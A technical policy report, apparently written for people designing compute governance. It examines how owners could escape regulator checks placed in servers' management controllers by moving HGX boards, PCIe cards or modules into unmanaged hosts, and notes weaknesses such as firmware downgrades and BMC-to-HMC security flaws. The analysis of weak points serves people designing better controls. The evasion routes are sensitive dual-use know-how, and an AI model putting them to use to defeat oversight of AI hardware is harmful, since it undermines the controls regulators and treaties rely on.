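# Running AI accelerators outside governed servers to escape controls placed in the management controller

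## Management controllers, and what it means to take an accelerator out of a governed server

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning, each packaged with its own fast memory. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia makes most of those. Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators at once, so the hardware is an obvious target for regulation or treaty inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: training runs need physical sites with a large power supply, states can restrict who gets advanced chips, and the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do.

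Some proposals would put the regulator's checks in the management controller of the server that houses the accelerator. This controller is a small separate computer that monitors the server and can switch it on and off. A governed server is one whose management controller carries out monitoring or enforcement on behalf of a regulator, a vendor or a treaty body. The approach is attractive because engineers can change the controller on machines already in data centres. But the controller does none of the computing, so an owner can escape the checks by moving the accelerator to a server whose controller enforces nothing. This move is relocation, and the receiving server is an unmanaged host.

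### The parts of an AI server

A typical eight-accelerator server consists of two large assemblies, the GPU baseboard and the host. The baseboard carries the accelerator modules and the links between them. Nvidia calls its version HGX, and the GPUs on it exchange data over NVLink, a fast direct connection routed by NVSwitch chips. The host comprises the CPUs, main board, power supplies, cooling and chassis. Programs start on the host's CPUs, which send work and data to the accelerators over PCIe, the standard expansion bus of servers and desktop PCs.

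Accelerators come in three formats, and the format largely determines how much of the server must be removed with the accelerator. A PCIe card fits the expansion slot of an ordinary server or PC. An SXM module, Nvidia's proprietary format for data-centre GPUs, lies flat on a baseboard made for it and doesn't fit any standard slot. An OAM module also lies flat on a baseboard, but it follows an open format from the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware designs, and several of Nvidia's competitors use it.

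The host's management controller is the baseboard management controller (BMC). Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) describes it as a specialised processor present in virtually every server. An administrator can use it to reach the machine over a network, switch its power, read its sensors, update its firmware and collect its error logs, whatever the main system is doing. The hardware is modest. Supermicro, a large server maker, builds its current BMCs around the ASPEED AST2600, which has two small Arm cores, and gives each one a 1-gigabit network connection.

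Large GPU baseboards often have their own management processor. On Nvidia's boards it is the HGX management controller (HMC), which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), a security notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, treats as separate from the BMC. Raineri and Ramachandran (2025), in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, explain that many add-on compute boards contain their own controller and that the server's BMC merges that controller's data into its own. An administrator therefore sees the two systems as one machine. Their firmware stays separate, however. For the DGX B300, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists the host's BMC and the GPU tray as different update targets, and Lenovo notes that updating the HMC on one of its compute trays also updates the processor and GPU firmware.

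The HMC is part of the baseboard, so relocating the baseboard moves the HMC too but leaves the BMC behind in the host.

Older servers have the BMC on the main board. Many newer ones have it on a plug-in card that follows an Open Compute Project standard, the datacenter secure control module (DC-SCM). Cloudflare adopted the card mostly to save money and for convenience. Main boards now need expensive circuit-board material to carry fast memory and PCIe signals, but the slow BMC does not, and one card design can serve several generations of server. The card is removable, and Lenovo's *System I/O board replacement*, a page from a service manual for an AI server, shows technicians how to remove and install it.

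### What a controller can do to an accelerator

A BMC's bluntest control is cutting the power. On the DGX B300, an administrator can use the BMC to start, stop or power-cycle the whole chassis. Control over individual accelerators depends on the board and the firmware. AMI, which sells BMC firmware, offers an add-on for Nvidia GPUs that enables and disables individual devices on platforms with or without an HMC. If the board's design lets the BMC control an accelerator's reset signal, the BMC can also hold the chip in reset, so that it has power but executes nothing.

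A power cap can slow a GPU without stopping it. In the worked example for the DGX B200 in NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the BMC accepts a limit between 200 and 1,000 watts for each GPU and rejects a request for 50 watts as out of range. A GPU held at 200 watts still computes. To stop the work, a regulator would have to use the power switch, and if that switch acts on the whole chassis, it also stops every permitted job on the machine.

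The same interface reports each GPU's current power draw, temperature and total energy use. On DGX H100 and H200 systems, it also reports the number of GPUs available. Supermicro's feature list adds a history of power readings and an inventory of components. Together, these provide a fair record of when a server was busy, how heavily it was used and with how many accelerators.

Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or other heavy computing. Classifiers do better when they also use network traffic and the accelerators' internal utilisation, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy in identifying AI training this way across ten model architectures. But that figure comes from cooperative cloud settings, and no one has systematically tested such classifiers against an owner who disguises the workload.

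### What the controller misses

The deeper limit is that a BMC sits off the main data path, so data flows between CPUs, accelerators and network cards without passing through it. Its link is also much too slow to carry that data. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of ways to attach governance checks to AI chips, put the memory traffic of an Nvidia H100 at about 3 terabytes a second, its NVLink traffic at 900 gigabytes a second and its PCIe traffic at 128. Cloudflare notes that the AST2600's PCIe link runs at 5 gigatransfers a second, against 32 for the PCIe generation in Cloudflare's new servers. One lane at 5 gigatransfers carries roughly half a gigabyte a second. Even if the controller had permission to read the accelerator's memory directly, copying the 80 gigabytes of a single H100 over that lane would take nearly three minutes,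 and in that time the H100 could read through its whole memory some 6,000 times. The controller could take an occasional sample at that rate, but it could not follow the computation.

The permission is doubtful. Nvidia supports direct reads of GPU memory by other companies' devices, but Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts and isolates a customer's workload, blocks these reads. They add that an attacker may find it easier to feed false readings to a DC-SCM because it is off the main data path. This is a reasonable worry even when nobody moves an accelerator, because the owner has physical possession of the sensors, the board and everything between them.

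Dell's BMC also omits the GPU baseboard from its inventory screen by design while the server is off, according to Dell's support article *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*. Anyone who relies on that screen can't tell whether the baseboard is missing until someone turns the server on.

### Why anyone would put governance there

Petrie and Aarne would rather put the checks in a guarantee processor, a small auditable chip that monitors what the accelerator does. Their study belongs to a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which the British research funder ARIA commissioned. The full design pairs each AI chip with a guarantee processor and seals both in a secure enclosure, a casing that shows or responds to attempts to get inside. The best place for the guarantee processor is on the accelerator's own board or in its main chip, where signals are hard to reach and removal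 is even harder. The series overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), lists possible uses: confirming roughly where a chip is, limiting the total computation that goes into a model, or refusing to run certain workloads without a current licence.

The objection to building checks into accelerators is that it would take years. Petrie and Aarne cite work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, which suggests that an old accelerator generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. They add roughly 1 to 4 years for designers to get the changes into all the leading accelerators. By this estimate, accelerators with built-in checks would displace the rest from frontier work 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins working on them in earnest. A manufacturer that started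 in October 2026 would reach that point between the middle of 2030 and the autumn of 2034. If the growth in computing power slowed, old chips would stay useful for longer and the displacement would take more time.

Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate by Aarne and others for on-chip metering: 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years for the hardware to spread widely enough. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they don't independently confirm each other. The individual figures are also uncertain. Petrie and Aarne describe the 1-to-4-year figure as a rough estimate, and Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Still, only a large error would make the total short enough to help with hardware already on order.

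So they also consider retrofits, in which a third party could plug a guarantee processor into a spare PCIe slot or swap an existing part for a version that runs the checks. They name the network card, the DC-SCM and the "hardware management controller", by which they mean the BMC and not Nvidia's HMC. The DC-SCM looks easiest to change. It matters little to the accelerators' performance, it already has access to power readings, and a technician can replace it without touching the main board. They suggest retrofitting might matter most for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips and so would never receive a generation with the checks built in.

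The network card is better placed than the BMC. It sits on the path between servers, handles up to 800 gigabits a second in current models, and can monitor how a large training job divides its work among machines. It also costs more to replace, because the big cloud companies have built their own network hardware and protocols around it. But in most servers it has the same basic weakness as the BMC, because it is part of the host and an owner can leave it behind when removing the accelerator.

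A regulator who puts controls in the management controller also has to deal with differences between vendors. The Open Compute Project introduces its framework for managing accelerators by observing that vendors' management interfaces have little in common. A governing controller written for one vendor's baseboard would therefore need new work for another's. The framework is an attempt to fix this mismatch for both PCIe cards and baseboards.

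Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to decouple from an accelerator than hardware that is part of the accelerator. They suggest a retrofitted secure enclosure as a possible defence. The warning largely fits a governing controller with no such enclosure, because the BMC and the accelerator are separate parts, on separate boards in most large machines, and technicians take those boards apart for routine repairs. How much easier the decoupling is depends on the accelerator and the machine.

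### The escape as an argument

Escape by relocation rests on four premises.

1. The accelerator works without any proof that its governing controller is present.
2. Another host can supply what the accelerator needs.
3. The accelerator is worth enough in its new host to repay the cost of the move and the performance lost.
4. Nobody discovers the removal in time to prevent the use that the owner has in mind.

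If all four conditions are true of an accelerator, checks that exist only in the controller will not stop a determined owner. The escape fails if any one condition is false, so the people designing the rules need to prevent only one.

Whether an accelerator requires proof about its controller depends on its design. In the functions that vendors document, the controller sets a limit or cuts the power, and the accelerator complies. A lock would need an accelerator that will not run until it has verified something about the controller or received a fresh licence. Petrie and colleagues imagine a guarantee processor that blocks its chip unless the processor gets a firmware update about every three months. Even then, the pairing has to withstand physical tampering. They call it "a very difficult problem" to make sure that nobody swaps out the governing chip in drones and other military systems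 once a conflict starts.

An accelerator needs its host to provide power at the right voltages, enough cooling for a chip that can give off as much as 1,200 watts, a data connection to a CPU, and drivers that recognise it. Baseboards also need power sequencing, in which their supplies come on, and their chips leave reset, in a required order. This is ordinary engineering that some company does for every server on the market. For any given accelerator, the open question is whether someone other than the original manufacturer can do it, and how well.

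Whether relocating an accelerator is worthwhile depends on the owner's alternatives. An owner cannot break the rule while running the accelerator at full speed in its old server, so the options are to comply, buy or rent hardware elsewhere, or relocate. An owner whom a treaty bars from a training run may gladly accept a relocated accelerator at half the speed, but one who only finds the reporting a nuisance will not spend a week's labour and void a warranty to avoid it.

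The kind of adversary matters most for discovery. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who want to cheat without anyone knowing, from overt ones, who are prepared to break the arrangement openly. Covert owners risk discovery as soon as they remove an accelerator, because the governed server either stops reporting or reports fewer GPUs. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, with an investigation whenever one is missed. But accelerators also break and servers go down for maintenance, so a missing signal doesn't prove removal without an inspection. An owner may be able to pass off a few missing accelerators among thousands as repairs, but would struggle to explain hundreds at once.

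An owner who acts openly barely needs the fourth premise. A state that has left an agreement and kept its chips will not mind inspectors knowing, unless the inspectors' governments can act before it finishes its computation. This is why Petrie and Aarne hold that evidence of tampering is enough for verification, while a promise about future use needs hardware that disables the accelerator when someone attacks it. A governing BMC can provide at most evidence of tampering, because it cannot disable an accelerator that has been removed from its server.

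### Three depths of relocation

Relocating an accelerator can mean anything from rehousing a large assembly to salvaging one component. How much is moved matters because a check stays with the accelerator only if the part containing it is moved too.

| What moves | What comes along | What the owner must find or make | Where a check could sit and still come along |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole GPU baseboard | All its accelerators, the links between them, and the HMC if it has one | A host with suitable power, cooling, PCIe connections and software | The baseboard, the module or the chip |
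| A single module or card | One accelerator with its memory and its own small circuit board | A free slot, another baseboard or an adapter, plus a host | The module or the chip |
| A bare chip | The processor, with any memory inside the same package | A new circuit board with everything the old one did for the chip, plus a host | The chip |

Moving the whole baseboard keeps the most value, since eight GPUs with their NVLink connections intact can still train a model together at full speed. It also requires the least knowledge of how the board works. However, the baseboard is large, heavy and conspicuous, has demanding requirements, and still contains the HMC. If a regulator could get checks into the HMC's firmware, this is the only way of removing the accelerators that would leave those checks in place.

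A single accelerator is easier to hide and house, but it loses its fast links to neighbouring accelerators unless the owner can rebuild them. Format matters a great deal for anyone removing just one accelerator. People routinely move PCIe cards between computers, as the makers intended, but an SXM or OAM module is designed to work on a baseboard.

Moving a bare chip means removing the processor from its circuit board and soldering it to another. This leaves behind any controls in the old server, on the baseboard or on the module's own board, so only controls inside the chip itself can still restrict its use. The move requires specialised equipment and skill, and a new board that somebody has to design or obtain. However, the owner can build that board to fit an ordinary computer.

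### A host with an ordinary controller will do

The unmanaged host can be an improvised machine with its BMC removed, but for most purposes an ordinary server with an ordinary BMC is better. The BMC runs the fans, monitors temperatures, helps switch the machine on, and on large systems passes instructions to the HMC, all of which benefit a relocated baseboard. The old server was governed because its controller ran the regulator's software and the regulator had authority over that software, and neither is true of a BMC that only the owner controls.

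Controllers without treaty rules are the normal product. Supermicro signs its BMC firmware so that the BMC can reject altered versions. The signature shows only that the firmware came from Supermicro, and the firmware contains no treaty rules, so an owner looking for an unmanaged host has no reason to alter it. Owners who want more control can design their own controller, as Cloudflare did. It worked with Lenovo on its own DC-SCM, runs one image of the open-source OpenBMC firmware across several server platforms, and contributed the design files to the Open Compute Project. Antmicro (2025), an engineering company, has since announced a fully open-source reference design for version 2.1 of the DC-SCM standard. An owner with a compatible card might be able to leave the accelerator in place and change only the controller.

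This makes any scheme that governs only some servers hard to enforce. The regulator would have to account for every host that could take the accelerator, including hosts built before the rule existed and hosts sold without AI hardware.

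## Moving a whole eight-GPU HGX board into another chassis

An owner who wants eight GPUs to keep working together will try to move the entire HGX board, and Nvidia has published much of what the new host must provide. In May 2022 it gave the Open Compute Project the *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) for the board that carries its H100 GPUs. The specification lists the dimensions, connectors and electrical limits that another company needs to design a chassis around the board. Norton and Ober wanted makers of competing accelerators to build boards of the same shape, which could then use the chassis already on sale for HGX.

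The board holds eight SXM modules from Nvidia's Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200) and the four NVSwitch chips that link them.

| Requirement | Figure in the specification | What the new host must have |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Up to 6,860 watts at a nominal 48 to 54 volts | Server-grade power supplies |
| Data | One 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link for each GPU, and a small extra link for the NVLink switches | Eight full-width PCIe links that lead to its CPUs |
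| Management | Low-speed connections separate from the data links, one of them for the HMC | A BMC that can use them, if the board needs one |
| Cooling | Air at 5 to 40 °C where it enters the board | Fans and ducts strong enough for the full heat output |
| Size and weight | 553 × 416 × 153 mm, about 32 kg with heat sinks | A tray made to fit |

The power figure assumes that each GPU draws 700 watts, or 5,600 for all eight, which leaves 1,260 for everything else on the board. An owner moving a thousand GPUs would have 125 boards, which would weigh about four tonnes and draw nearly 860 kilowatts in total, not counting the new hosts' CPUs, fans and network cards. One board might go unnoticed in an existing machine room, but 125 need a site with an industrial electricity supply.

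### A board made for other companies' chassis

Norton and Ober leave the chassis and its cooling to the company that builds the server (the "adopter"). The chassis can go in a standard 19-inch rack or in one of the Open Compute Project's own racks. Power can reach the board through its main connectors or by cable. The cables can come from any source that meets the electrical limits, such as a power supply or a bus bar (the shared conductor that feeds a whole rack). These requirements don't tie the board to one make of server or to a particular machine.

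The CPUs and GPUs can be in separate boxes. Meta (2022) describes its older Zion platform as three boxes, one each for the CPUs, switches and GPUs, connected by external cables. Its successor, Grand Teton, puts everything in one chassis, which Meta says improves signal quality and cooling and makes the machines easier to deploy. NVIDIA (2022) says that Grand Teton uses H100 GPUs and that it collaborated with Meta on the design. A big customer can evidently design its own host, but Meta had a hardware organisation and the manufacturer's help.

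The NVSwitches are on the board, so the fast links between the GPUs move with it. NVIDIA notes that NVLink could join at most eight GPUs before its rack-scale GB200 system. A relocated Hopper board therefore keeps its whole NVLink group, and its GPUs can exchange data as fast as they did in the governed server.

The network links between servers stay behind when the board is moved. Supermicro's *System Specifications* for a chassis that takes the newer B200 board lists eight expansion slots for the network cards that provide these links, one per GPU. An owner who moves one board to run a model, or to fine-tune a modest one, can do without those cards. Training a large model across many boards would also require network cards, cables and switches at the new site.

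Integration therefore makes the board harder to split but doesn't tie it to one host. Server makers expect technicians to remove it, and Norton and Ober rate its connectors for 200 insertions and removals. They also list the screws that hold each GPU, so that a technician can remove a faulty GPU and return it to the manufacturer. The owner of a relocated board can likewise replace a dead GPU if a spare SXM module is available.

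Dell tells technicians who replace the A100 board in its XE9680 server to leave the GPUs alone, since the new board arrives with eight already attached. For a B200 board, Lenovo's *Remove the GPU baseboard* requires a trained technician, a second person and a lift rated for 181 kilograms to carry the sliding assembly that contains the board. Lenovo also has the technician remove the GPUs and heat sinks before lifting the board out. Lenovo's *Install the SXM GPU board*, which covers an older board with four A100s, also requires trained technicians. A data centre that repairs its own AI servers probably employs people who can do this work.

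### What the specification leaves out

The chapter on hardware management is barely longer than a sentence. It names the kinds of management signal on the board and refers the reader to a map of the connections. Norton and Ober do not explain what the HMC does with those signals, which of them the board needs to start, or what happens if they are missing.

Other gaps affect anyone who designs a host from scratch. Norton and Ober refer to a separate Nvidia document, the HGX Platform Design Guide, for the layout of the PCIe connections, and to further Nvidia documents for the power supply and for a simulation of the board's power input. Open Compute Project's *NVIDIA contributes H100 Tensor Core based HGX baseboard physical spec to OCP* lists the physical specification, a list and map of the connections, and drawings as the contents of the donated package, but does not list the design guide.

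Nvidia has a fuller specification for managing the eight-GPU Hopper board, but it was not part of the public contribution. Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists it as "Out-of-Band Management", meaning management through controllers instead of the main operating system, with a document number in NVOnline, Nvidia's document portal for its partners.

These omissions hinder an owner improvising a host more than one who buys a server. A server maker has already read the guide, laid out the PCIe links, chosen the power supplies and written BMC firmware that works with the board, so the buyer doesn't need to see the documents. The documents also can't be very closely held, because most of the world's large server brands and contract manufacturers build HGX systems, according to Norton and Ober.

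### Where a compatible chassis comes from

Norton and Ober put the number of HGX systems in production in 2022 at hundreds of thousands, counting earlier generations. SiliconANGLE (2024) called the H100 board design a de facto standard for AI servers. Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro all make chassis for HGX boards, and companies such as Meta design their own.

Some chassis accept more than one type of board. Dell (2024) lists replacement videos for both A100 and H100 hardware in the XE9680, and the H100 board video lasts less than twelve minutes. Norton and Ober kept the same default arrangement of clock and reset signals as on the eight-GPU A100 board, which must have helped server makers carry their designs over. But the shared XE9680 name doesn't prove that an owner can swap boards without changing other parts.

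Lenovo's machines are unusually modular. StorageReview's *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR685a V3 and SR680a V3 GPU Servers* describes an outer casing that holds a server in the top two rack units and GPUs, switches and PCIe connections in the six below. The upper server comes in Intel and AMD versions, and the lower part takes Nvidia or AMD GPU boards. If the governing BMC sits in the upper server, the owner might be able to escape its controls by replacing that server with an unmanaged one, without moving the GPUs.

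Vendors can often buy boards of this kind on the open market too and integrate them into their own systems, according to *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules* (2025) from DMTF, the industry body that maintains the standard interface for managing servers. Technicians may service or replace a board independently of the machine around it, so a board and its chassis don't always stay together. When a board fails and nobody replaces it, an empty chassis of the right type remains.

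#### The B200 and B300 boards

The 2022 specification covers only Hopper boards, so its figures are a poor guide to later ones. Power is the clearest difference. Eight GPUs running at the DGX B200's upper per-GPU limit can draw 8,000 watts, more than the maximum for the entire Hopper board. A chassis with only enough power and cooling for an H100 board could not run a B200 board at full speed, even if the connectors fitted.

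A reseller's page, IT Creations' *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR680a V3 Server*, lists one Lenovo model with H100, H200 or B200 boards. Lenovo's service pages suggest that the versions differ inside, because technicians have to remove different assemblies to reach the H100 and B200 boards. The same reseller's *Lenovo ThinkSystem SR680a V4 GPU Server* lists a newer model for the B300. An owner should therefore expect to match the chassis to the board's generation, and a regulator could count possible hosts the same way. Far fewer servers can host a B300 board than there are HGX servers in total.

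Network hardware has also moved closer to the GPUs. Lenovo's B200 board carries a ConnectX-7, one of Nvidia's network cards, which technicians remove and reuse when they replace the board. The B300 listing describes the GPUs as connecting through the newer ConnectX-8, but it uses one name for both the network adapter and the NVSwitch, so it doesn't establish whether the network hardware is on the GPU board. If it is, a governance check inside it would move with the GPUs, whereas in most older servers the owner could leave such a check behind with the host. Even then, the owner might be able to remove the network hardware from the board.

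#### Supply in China

Lenovo, a Chinese company that sells worldwide, offers servers for Hopper, B200 and B300 boards, so at least one Chinese-owned maker has working designs for all of them. Its product list doesn't show how many of these chassis are in China, who can buy them there, or what other Chinese server makers produce. An estimate of how many boards could be moved at once would depend a good deal on those facts. For smaller numbers, the chassis is unlikely to be the obstacle, because anyone who already has HGX servers has chassis that fit HGX boards.

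### Whether the board needs a host BMC

An improvised host might have no BMC. Norton and Ober do not say whether the board would start and compute without one. Nvidia's notes for its DGX servers and Lenovo's manuals contain some clues but no answer.

A board that is already running may be able to do without the BMC for a short time. An administrator of a DGX H100 or H200 can restart the BMC completely, and NVIDIA's *Known Issues* warns that the HMC may restart with it. The warning mentions a USB port that occasionally becomes unreachable and a short delay in readings from the GPU board, but not interrupted GPU jobs. Customers would surely want to know if a restart stopped their jobs, so the omission is mildly reassuring for an owner who hopes to do without the BMC. But the omission doesn't prove that jobs keep running, and a board that tolerates losing the BMC for a few minutes may still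 not work if it never had one.

Start-up may be more demanding. In Nvidia's code for the GB200, a later machine that puts CPUs and GPUs on one board, the host BMC helps switch on the hardware (Olberding, 2025). The GB200 is not an HGX board, so the code does not show what an HGX host must do, but it is a reason not to assume that power and a PCIe connection are enough.

Whether the board needs a working BMC hardly matters to an owner who buys a ready-made HGX server, because that server comes with an ordinary BMC that works with the board. Such a requirement would rule out only the crudest hosts.

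The published standards also don't suggest that a board would work only with the governing BMC. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, an early draft by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, covers attestation, in which a device uses cryptography to prove its identity and report which firmware it is running. For single accelerator cards, the management controller requests the proof and the accelerator supplies it. A governed server could use this to recognise a particular accelerator or detect altered firmware, but an unmanaged host can skip the request. To lock accelerators to governed servers, the accelerator would have to check the management controller instead.

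In *Redfish Aggregation*, OpenBMC's documentation for merging the two controllers' data, the host BMC does all the extra work. The controller on the add-on board receives no sign that another controller is presenting its data as part of a larger machine, so this function, at least, would not let an HMC detect that its board had changed hosts either.

### What the HMC does, and what happens when it fails

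Blocker and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, require any baseboard with several accelerators to have its own management controller, and they name HGX as an example. The controller's two main channels are a network interface for detailed monitoring and firmware updates, and a simpler, direct connection for readings the host needs often, above all power and temperature. The controller also takes part in attestation, which the host's BMC can direct through it.

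The frequent readings matter because the host cools the board with its own fans. A host without these readings might have to run its fans hard all the time or risk overheating the board. Poor cooling can slow the GPUs. According to Lenovo's page on the four-GPU A100 board, the system may put them into an emergency low-power state when the room is warmer than 30 °C. The HMC is therefore of some practical use to an owner who has moved a board and wants to run it at full speed.

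The GPUs can also be observed from the server's operating system. In Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a troubleshooting guide for the H100 and H200, technicians check the GPUs' health there with a utility that comes with Nvidia's driver. The utility lists the eight GPUs and their memory errors. Ordinary computing work uses the same driver, so the owner of an unmanaged host would have the utility too.

HMCs sometimes fail or go undetected. NVIDIA's firmware notes for the DGX H100 and H200 record a rare fault, since corrected, in which the HMC might not appear in the BMC after the BMC restarted. For the GB200, NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* describes how an administrator can force a restart when the HMC stops responding, and warns that some resets can affect the system's availability or restart the host. Dell's list of repair videos for the XE9680 includes one on replacing the HMC card,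 so customers evidently need to do it.

None of this shows whether the eight GPUs on an HGX board would keep computing if the HMC failed, or start if it were missing. Olberding's GB200 code has separate paths for boards with and without an HMC, so Nvidia doesn't consider the part indispensable in every product. Nvidia presumably knows the answer for HGX boards, and anyone with a board could test it. A regulator would need to ask Nvidia or run the test before relying on the HMC, because a board that runs without its HMC also runs without any rule that the HMC enforces.

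### A rule in the host BMC or in the HMC

A rule in the host BMC stays in the old server when the board is moved, and that BMC can only report that the board is gone. Someone still needs to check that report on site. When a fan is missing from a DGX H100, for example, the BMC keeps showing a speed of 1,848 revolutions a minute, and NVIDIA advises customers to check in person. That fault is cosmetic and affects fans, not GPUs, but it shows that a BMC can keep displaying a reading for a part that is no longer there.

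In October 2025 Raineri and Ramachandran announced a project to define a common way of managing platforms with GPUs. A common interface would let a regulator who prefers to put controls in the host BMC use much the same software on many makers' BMCs. It would also make it easier for an evader to fit a GPU board into a host from a different maker.

The HMC looks like a better place for the rule than the host BMC, mainly because it normally stays with the GPUs when the board is moved. It is also an Nvidia part on an Nvidia board, whichever company built the server, so Nvidia could in principle write one version of the rule for each generation of board. A rule in the host BMC would need work from Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and every other server maker.

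The HMC moves with the board only if the owner leaves it attached. Lenovo's *Remove the HMC card* shows it as a separate card held by two screws on the H100 and H200 board. Lenovo's B200 card also has two screws, and its B300 card has one. As part of normal service, technicians replacing a B200 board move the HMC card from the old board to the new one. The card therefore evidently works on a different board, at least when a technician transfers it in an authorised repair. Unless Nvidia pairs each card with its board, a regulator would have to track spare HMC cards as well as GPUs.

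A second weakness is the HMC's relationship with the host BMC. After the move, the host BMC belongs entirely to the owner, and DMTF's guidance lets it manage the HMC's user accounts and other access controls. This suits data centre administrators, who want to run the server as one machine, but not a regulator, who needs the HMC to be secure against its own host.

Security flaws have further weakened the separation between the BMC and the HMC. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes a flaw in the eight-GPU Hopper board that could let someone with administrative control of the BMC gain the same control of the HMC. Six months later, INCIBE published a notice of the same kind of flaw in the GB200, GB300 and B300. The notices concern particular faults and do not mean that every BMC administrator can take over every HMC, but this kind of flaw has now appeared in two generations of hardware. It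 is a serious bug for any data-centre operator to patch, and it would also have breached the only barrier between the owner and a regulator's controls in the HMC.

A rule added in a firmware update would also depend on the owner installing it. On the DGX B300, Nvidia has administrators send updates for the GPU tray through the host's BMC. The update in Nvidia's example is named as a signed package. Signing can keep out home-made firmware, but the owner could still refuse a new version or go back to an older signed version that lacks the rule. Nvidia's notes for the DGX H100 and H200 treat downgrading firmware as an ordinary operation, though since a recent release they exclude the retimers, chips that clean up PCIe signals crossing the board. Nvidia would have to block downgrades of the HMC's firmware in a similar way before the owner decided to move the board.

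Communication with the regulator would also run through the new host, whose owner can cut it off. Under a rule that depends on sending reports, the regulator would then learn only that the reports had stopped. A time limit like the one Petrie and colleagues imagine for their guarantee processor would be more effective, because the HMC could restrict the GPUs once its licence expired, even without any outside connection. This works only if the owner can't replace the card, restore older firmware or run the board without an HMC.

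Nvidia could close most of these gaps by making the GPUs run only after they had verified an approved HMC. The GPUs would then perform the decisive check, with the HMC holding the key. The regulator would therefore need changes to the GPUs' firmware or hardware, which putting the rule in the management controller was meant to avoid.

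## Single GPUs in ordinary computers: PCIe cards and SXM modules on adapters

An owner who doesn't need eight GPUs working together can remove them from the governed server and use them individually in ordinary computers. A PCIe card then needs a suitable slot, enough power and strong airflow, and an SXM module also needs an adapter. Hobbyists have shown that adapters work for a module from 2017, but there is little evidence that they work for newer ones. Losing the fast links between GPUs greatly hinders training large models but has very little effect on running small ones.

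### Cards made for standard slots

PCIe cards are the easiest accelerators to relocate because their makers sell them as parts for other companies' computers. In May 2024, Lenovo Press listed nine Lenovo server models that accept the 80-gigabyte H100 card and two that accept the eight-GPU HGX H100 board. Seven of the nine are general-purpose servers that each hold two to four cards, and three of those seven can run the card under Windows 11.

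Cards of this kind are still on sale. NVIDIA followed the H100 NVL, a 94-gigabyte version of the H100 card, with the H200 NVL, which it lists with 141 gigabytes of memory and a power limit of 600 watts. Dell's shop lists the H200 NVL without a server, as *NVIDIA H200 NVL, PCIe, 450W-600W, 141GB Passive, Double Wide, Full Height GPU*. AMD offers the Instinct MI350P, a card for standard air-cooled servers. According to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P Enterprise PCIe AI Inference Returns to Standard Servers*, buyers will compare it with the H200 NVL and NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 Server.

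None of these cards carries a B200 or B300. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, and the RTX Pro 6000 Server is a different product from the GPUs on Nvidia's HGX boards. An owner of B200s or B300s therefore probably has them as modules, which don't plug directly into a standard PCIe slot.

| Accelerator | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Maximum power | Direct link to other GPUs, both directions added |
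|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 350 W | 600 GB/s in pairs |
| H100 NVL card | 94 GB | 3.9 TB/s | 400 W | 600 GB/s in pairs |
| H200 NVL card | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 600 W | 900 GB/s in groups of two or four |
| H100 SXM module | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W | 900 GB/s among all eight on an HGX board |

Bridges, which are separate connectors, link neighbouring Nvidia cards. For the H100, Lenovo Press specifies three bridges for each pair. An owner can take the bridges along with the cards, so four H200 NVLs can keep the same fast links they had in the governed server if the new host's slots have the right spacing. AMD's MI350P has no such links. StorageReview notes that MI350Ps exchange all their data over PCIe, so they would work together just as well in any new host with equally good PCIe connections.

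Bridged cards also work separately. Sellers almost always presented the H100 NVL as a pair, but ServeTheHome's *Can You Run the 94GB NVIDIA H100 NVL PCIe* describes testing one card alone, and the driver's monitoring utility detected it.

AMD promotes the MI350P to companies that want to use the power, cooling and racks they already have. A regulator might be able to count the possible hosts for HGX boards, but not for cards that fit ordinary servers.

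### Server cards in desktop PCs

An owner who wants to hide a card in a desktop PC has more trouble, mostly with heat. Data-centre cards usually have a large heatsink and no fan. ServeTheHome's *AMD Intros Instinct MI350P Accelerator CDNA 4 Comes to PCIe Cards* explains that the server's own fans have to blow air through the MI350P. The card can draw 600 watts, the most the PCIe card standard allows, although AMD provides a slower 450-watt mode for servers that can't support that much. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA H200 NVL 141GB PCI-E 5.0 Passive 600W* says the H200 NVL works only in systems built to fit and cool it.

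Hobbyists have managed to cool cards that produce less heat. In *A100 PCIe isn't recognized by BIOS*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user reports that after four months of effort he had an A100 card working and well cooled in a desktop, using a third-party cooling kit. The A100 card is limited to 250 watts, however, so his success doesn't prove that a desktop can cool a 600-watt card.

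The motherboard can also be an obstacle. Before a computer can use a card, its start-up firmware has to reserve a range of addresses for the CPU to reach the card's memory. According to a reply in the same thread, some consumer boards fail to do this for an A100 but start anyway, so the operating system detects the card but can't use it. The reply recommends a workstation board. In *PC doesn't boot with A100*, another thread on the forum, a contributor says that Nvidia keeps no list of compatible consumer boards and that an A100 is not "plug-and-play" in the way a gaming card is.

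These problems would annoy a hobbyist with one card and one PC, but an owner with something to gain from relocation can buy a used server of a model on a list like Lenovo's. Such a server already has the airflow, power connectors and suitable firmware.

### V100 modules in home computers

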